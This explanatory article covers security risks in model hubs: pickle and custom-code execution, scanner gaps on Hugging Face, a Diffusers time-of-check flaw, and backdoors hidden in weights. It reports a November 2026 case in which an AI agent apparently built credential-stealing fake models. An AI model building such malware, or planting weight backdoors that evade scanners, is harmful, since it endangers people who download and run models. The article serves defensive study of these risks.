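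| Setting | Average comfort, off | Average comfort, on | Worried about code execution, off | Worried about code execution, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keras safe mode | 4.5 | 7.8 | 44 of 53 | 8 of 53 |
| PyTorch weights only | 5.9 | 7.0 | 28 of 53 | 13 of 53 |

The participants were right to prefer the protective settings, but they felt more comfortable with Keras's than with PyTorch's, which is stricter. Keras's name for its setting, "safe mode", may have helped. Some participants may also have seen a risk in PyTorch's setting because it requires users to find code for the model's structure themselves. The researchers recruited a small sample through social media and direct contact, so the exact figures may not hold for other users.

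### What a "Safe" label means

In the same survey, 39 of the 53 said they would feel more comfortable loading models from a hub that scans them. Hugging Face runs several scanners on its files:

- **ClamAV** is a general virus scanner that looks for known malware.
- **Picklescan** reads a pickle's instructions without following them and lists the suspicious modules that the file would import.
- **TruffleHog** looks for leaked credentials, which mostly protects the publisher.
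- **Protect AI's Guardian and JFrog's scanner**, from two outside companies, look for dangerous features of particular model formats.

Hugging Face shows the most severe scanner result, so a "Safe" label means that no scanner reported a problem, even if some couldn't read the file.

Several weeks after the flaws became public, Digregorio and colleagues tested this with Hugging Face's permission by uploading their own exploits and, for comparison, harmless models.

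| Uploaded model | Protect AI | JFrog | Final label |
|---|---|---|---|
| First Keras exploit | Unsafe | No issue | Unsafe |
| Second Keras exploit | Suspicious | Stuck in the queue | None |
| Third Keras exploit | No result | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| First and second Skops exploits | No issue | Not a model | Safe |
| Third Skops exploit | Unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| Harmless Keras model with custom code | Suspicious | Unsafe | Unsafe |
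| Harmless Keras model without custom code | No issue | No issue | Safe |

Using several scanners helped, since JFrog missed the first Keras exploit and Protect AI caught it. But two exploits got a "Safe" label because none of the scanners supported Skops, a format that Hugging Face promotes. The harmless model with custom code got the same "Unsafe" label as the real attacks, and users who see many such warnings may stop taking them seriously.

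By April 2025, Protect AI had scanned 4.47 million model versions and reported 352,000 unsafe or suspicious issues in 51,700 models. Researchers who monitored Hugging Face for three months found 91 malicious models. The methods and periods differ, but most of the 51,700 probably just contained something that could run code. A more accurate label than "unsafe or suspicious" would list the scanners that could parse the file and what they checked for.

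### Custom code on five platforms

Siddiq and colleagues looked for repositories whose tags or filenames showed that loading the model could run the publisher's Python code. They found 46,097 on five platforms. PyTorch Hub and OpenMMLab, a collection of models mainly for computer vision, rely entirely on such code.

| Platform | Share with custom code | Repositories with custom code | All repositories |
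|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch Hub | 100% | 26 | 26 |
| OpenMMLab | 100% | 16 | 16 |
| ModelScope | 4.6% | 3,193 | 68,736 |
| OpenCSG | 3.2% | 6,165 | 192,556 |
| Hugging Face | 1.7% | 36,697 | 2,107,935 |

A small share can still include very popular models, such as DeepSeek-R1, which the study uses as its example of custom code.

The researchers found that 67,009 of 128,487 Python files could run during loading, and checked those with several code analysis tools. On Hugging Face, one tool, Bandit, flagged 7.7% of the repositories with custom code, but 78% of its findings were assert statements, routine checks that are seldom a security problem. Another tool, Semgrep, flagged 4.6%, mostly for unsafe ways of loading data, including pickle. So custom code can reintroduce pickle's risks even when the published weights are in safetensors.

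A search for known malware patterns produced matches in 7% of the repositories. More than four-fifths of the matches were for a 3D graphics file format, which would be odd to find in Python code, so they are probably false. These results are evidence of careless programming but don't show how many repositories are malicious.

ClamAV, Picklescan and two other scanners found nothing in the code that runs when a model loads. The code may have been harmless, but these tools mainly examine model files and could easily miss harmful Python code. As of October 2025, only Hugging Face documented automatic scanning, and none of the five platforms isolated custom code while a model loaded.

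The study also reviewed 612 online discussions. Some developers in them wrongly thought that `trust_remote_code` only allowed the library to load metadata, and others confused it with pinning a revision. Pinning gives Tom the same code each time, but he still has to decide whether that code is safe.

### Scanners that don't give an answer

Lan, Pandurangan and colleagues tested three open-source scanners on 170 artificial files in *Beyond F1* (2026). They grouped near-identical files into 145 families, of which 70 were malicious, 65 were harmless and 10 contained damaged files with no correct answer. The table leaves out the damaged files.

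| Scanner | Malicious families detected | Harmless families flagged | Families without a verdict | Median time per file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelAudit | 70 of 70 | 60 of 65 | 0 of 135 | 0.96 seconds |
| ModelScan | 22 of 70 | 0 of 65 | 68 of 135 | 14.3 seconds |
| Fickling | 60 of 70 | 50 of 65 | 25 of 135 | 0.06 seconds |

All of ModelScan's verdicts were correct, so its accuracy would be 100% if only completed scans were counted. But it gave no verdict on about half of the families, including 48 of the malicious ones. If a hub treated those unfinished scans as clean, its users would be worse off than if it had reported no result.

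Fickling flagged every family on which it gave a verdict, so its warnings didn't help separate the malicious files from the harmless ones. ModelAudit was little better, flagging 130 of 135. Most of the harmless files were unusual pickles that used features capable of running code, so these results are less damning than they sound. A bank might want to block all such files, but a hub that called them malicious would annoy a lot of honest publishers.

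Running all three scanners and counting a file as flagged if any of them flagged it gave the same result as running ModelAudit alone. The extra scanners were useful only as a backup when another one failed to finish.

The study covers only pickle and PyTorch files, includes no real malware, and didn't test the commercial Guardian scanner that Hugging Face uses. Its error rates are therefore a poor guide to the reliability of the labels on Hugging Face, where ordinary files are much more common than in the study. Real attackers can also change their files to evade scanners.

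### A check that ran too early

A user who leaves custom code switched off can still end up running a stranger's program if the library checks that setting in the wrong place. This happened in Diffusers, Hugging Face's library for models that generate images, video and audio, which had more than 8.1 million downloads in July 2026 (The Hacker News, 2026).

Before version 0.38.0, Diffusers loaded a model roughly like this:

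1. It asked the hub for the configuration file.
2. It checked whether that file called for custom code. If so, it stopped unless Tom had allowed such code.
3. It sent a second request for the rest of the repository.
4. It built the model, running any custom code that the downloaded files now called for.

If the repository's owner changed the configuration between the two requests, the check read the harmless version and Tom's computer ran the changed one. Infosecurity Magazine's *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* reports that the gap between requests lasted about 0.3 seconds and that the attack worked only on a first download. Pinning a commit would probably have prevented the attack, because both requests would then have returned the same version.

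The other flaws didn't require the attacker to change anything at the right moment, although The Hacker News traces all the Diffusers flaws to this kind of timing gap. In one, the check and the loader handled a missing setting differently, so the loader ran a file that the check hadn't covered. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-44513*, the rest arose because Diffusers ran its check inside the download step, so code that reached the loader by another route, such as from a folder already on Tom's computer, could avoid the check.

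Version 0.38.0, released on 1 May 2026, makes the check at the point where Diffusers loads the code. The check should have been there from the start, since every route passes through that point. Zafran, the security company that found the flaws, had reported the first two six weeks earlier. Its *FaceHugger Vulnerabilities in Hugging Face Diffusers Open Door to Supply Chain Attacks* blames a wider habit of treating AI repositories as passive data. Zafran also found a similar flaw in Transformers, which Hugging Face's security team has acknowledged.

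### The fake models of November 2026

On 24 November 2026, a new Hugging Face account published llama-3.2-1b-tuned, falsely presenting it as a version of Meta's Llama model. The model's configuration file pointed to Python code that stole passwords and access tokens, and two pickle files contained the same code. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) describes JFrog's investigation.

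JFrog concluded that an AI agent had built the fake and then tested it on its own machine. Fourteen seconds after the upload, the program stole the agent's own API key and database password and posted them to Hugging Face. Nobody has identified the person directing the agent.

Five hours later, the same account returned under a new name and published mistral-7b-utterance. It had no weights, and Hugging Face showed no warning. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories the same day, and JFrog found no sign of real victims.

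Tom's default settings would have protected him. Current versions of PyTorch block the malicious pickles, and Transformers wouldn't have run the Python files without his permission. But the lack of a warning on the page could have misled him into allowing custom code. A hub could at least flag a repository that is labeled as a language model but contains no weights. This would also flag some legitimate repositories, but their owners could explain what the files are for.

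### What a hub could enforce

A hub has stronger options than a warning, though each has a cost.

| Rule | What it would stop | What it would break |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse pickle uploads | Code hidden in new pickle files | Models saved as complete Python objects; older publishing tools |
| Convert pickles to safetensors | Code in existing weights files, if users load the new copy | Models that store more than numbers |
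| Isolate custom code | Much of the theft of files and passwords | Code that needs the network, other files or direct use of a graphics card |
| Label custom code | Some careless use | Nothing |

A ban on all pickle files would be easy to enforce but harsh. A hub could instead refuse only the pickles that PyTorch's restricted loader would reject. Publishers could still upload plain weights as pickles, and the rule would mostly affect people who share complete scikit-learn models, who would have to switch to Skops or ONNX. Files already on the hub would need separate treatment, because deleting them would break every program that depends on them.

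Hugging Face already has a conversion tool, which creates a safetensors copy of a model and asks the repository's owner to accept it. Casey and colleagues collected more than 43,000 of these requests and found that most owners had ignored them. Anyone can ask the tool to convert any public model, so owners may reasonably hesitate to accept a request that a stranger started. Some developers also had loading errors or worse performance after converting.

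The hub could convert files without asking and keep the results beside the originals. It would then have to open strangers' pickles on its own servers, and would need to isolate them strictly, given how the July intruder got in. If Ines had signed her original files, her signature wouldn't cover the converted copy either.

Isolation is harder to impose on Tom's computer, which the hub doesn't control. But Hugging Face maintains Transformers and could make it run custom code in a separate process without access to the network or Tom's documents. This would be the most valuable of the four rules and probably the most unpopular, because it would slow some models down and stop others from working. Even when isolated, the code could change the model's answers.

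Human review works for OpenMMLab, which checks every contribution but has only 16 repositories. On Hugging Face, publishers created 4,898 repositories with custom code in April 2025 alone, or about 160 a day. A small team couldn't review all of those, but it could review the few that become popular.

Warning labels are easy to add, and Hugging Face already displays them for custom code, but the sample code on model pages, which people are likely to copy, doesn't include one. Transformers could go further and block custom code unless the user also specifies a commit. Scripts that follow the main branch would break, but most would need only one extra line, and a thief who later took over Ines's account couldn't change the code Tom runs. Requiring a commit and banning the riskier new pickles seems a reasonable place to start.

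### Harm in the numbers themselves

None of these rules helps if the harm is in what the model has learned. Suppose someone trains harbour-surge to forecast correctly everywhere except at one port, where it halves the predicted surge when wind and pressure take certain values. The weights would fit in a valid safetensors file, with no custom code and an ordinary configuration, so a malware scanner would find nothing wrong. Lan and colleagues say that scans like the ones they tested can't rule out backdoors in a model's weights.

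A signature can't rule this out either, and nobody can simply read the hidden rule from the weights, as they could read the instructions in a suspicious chat template. Tom should test the model's behaviour, but if the trigger appears in one of every million possible inputs, 10,000 random tests would have only about a 1% chance of finding it. He would do better to test the model on the storms that have flooded his harbour, though an attacker could have chosen conditions that no past storm matches.
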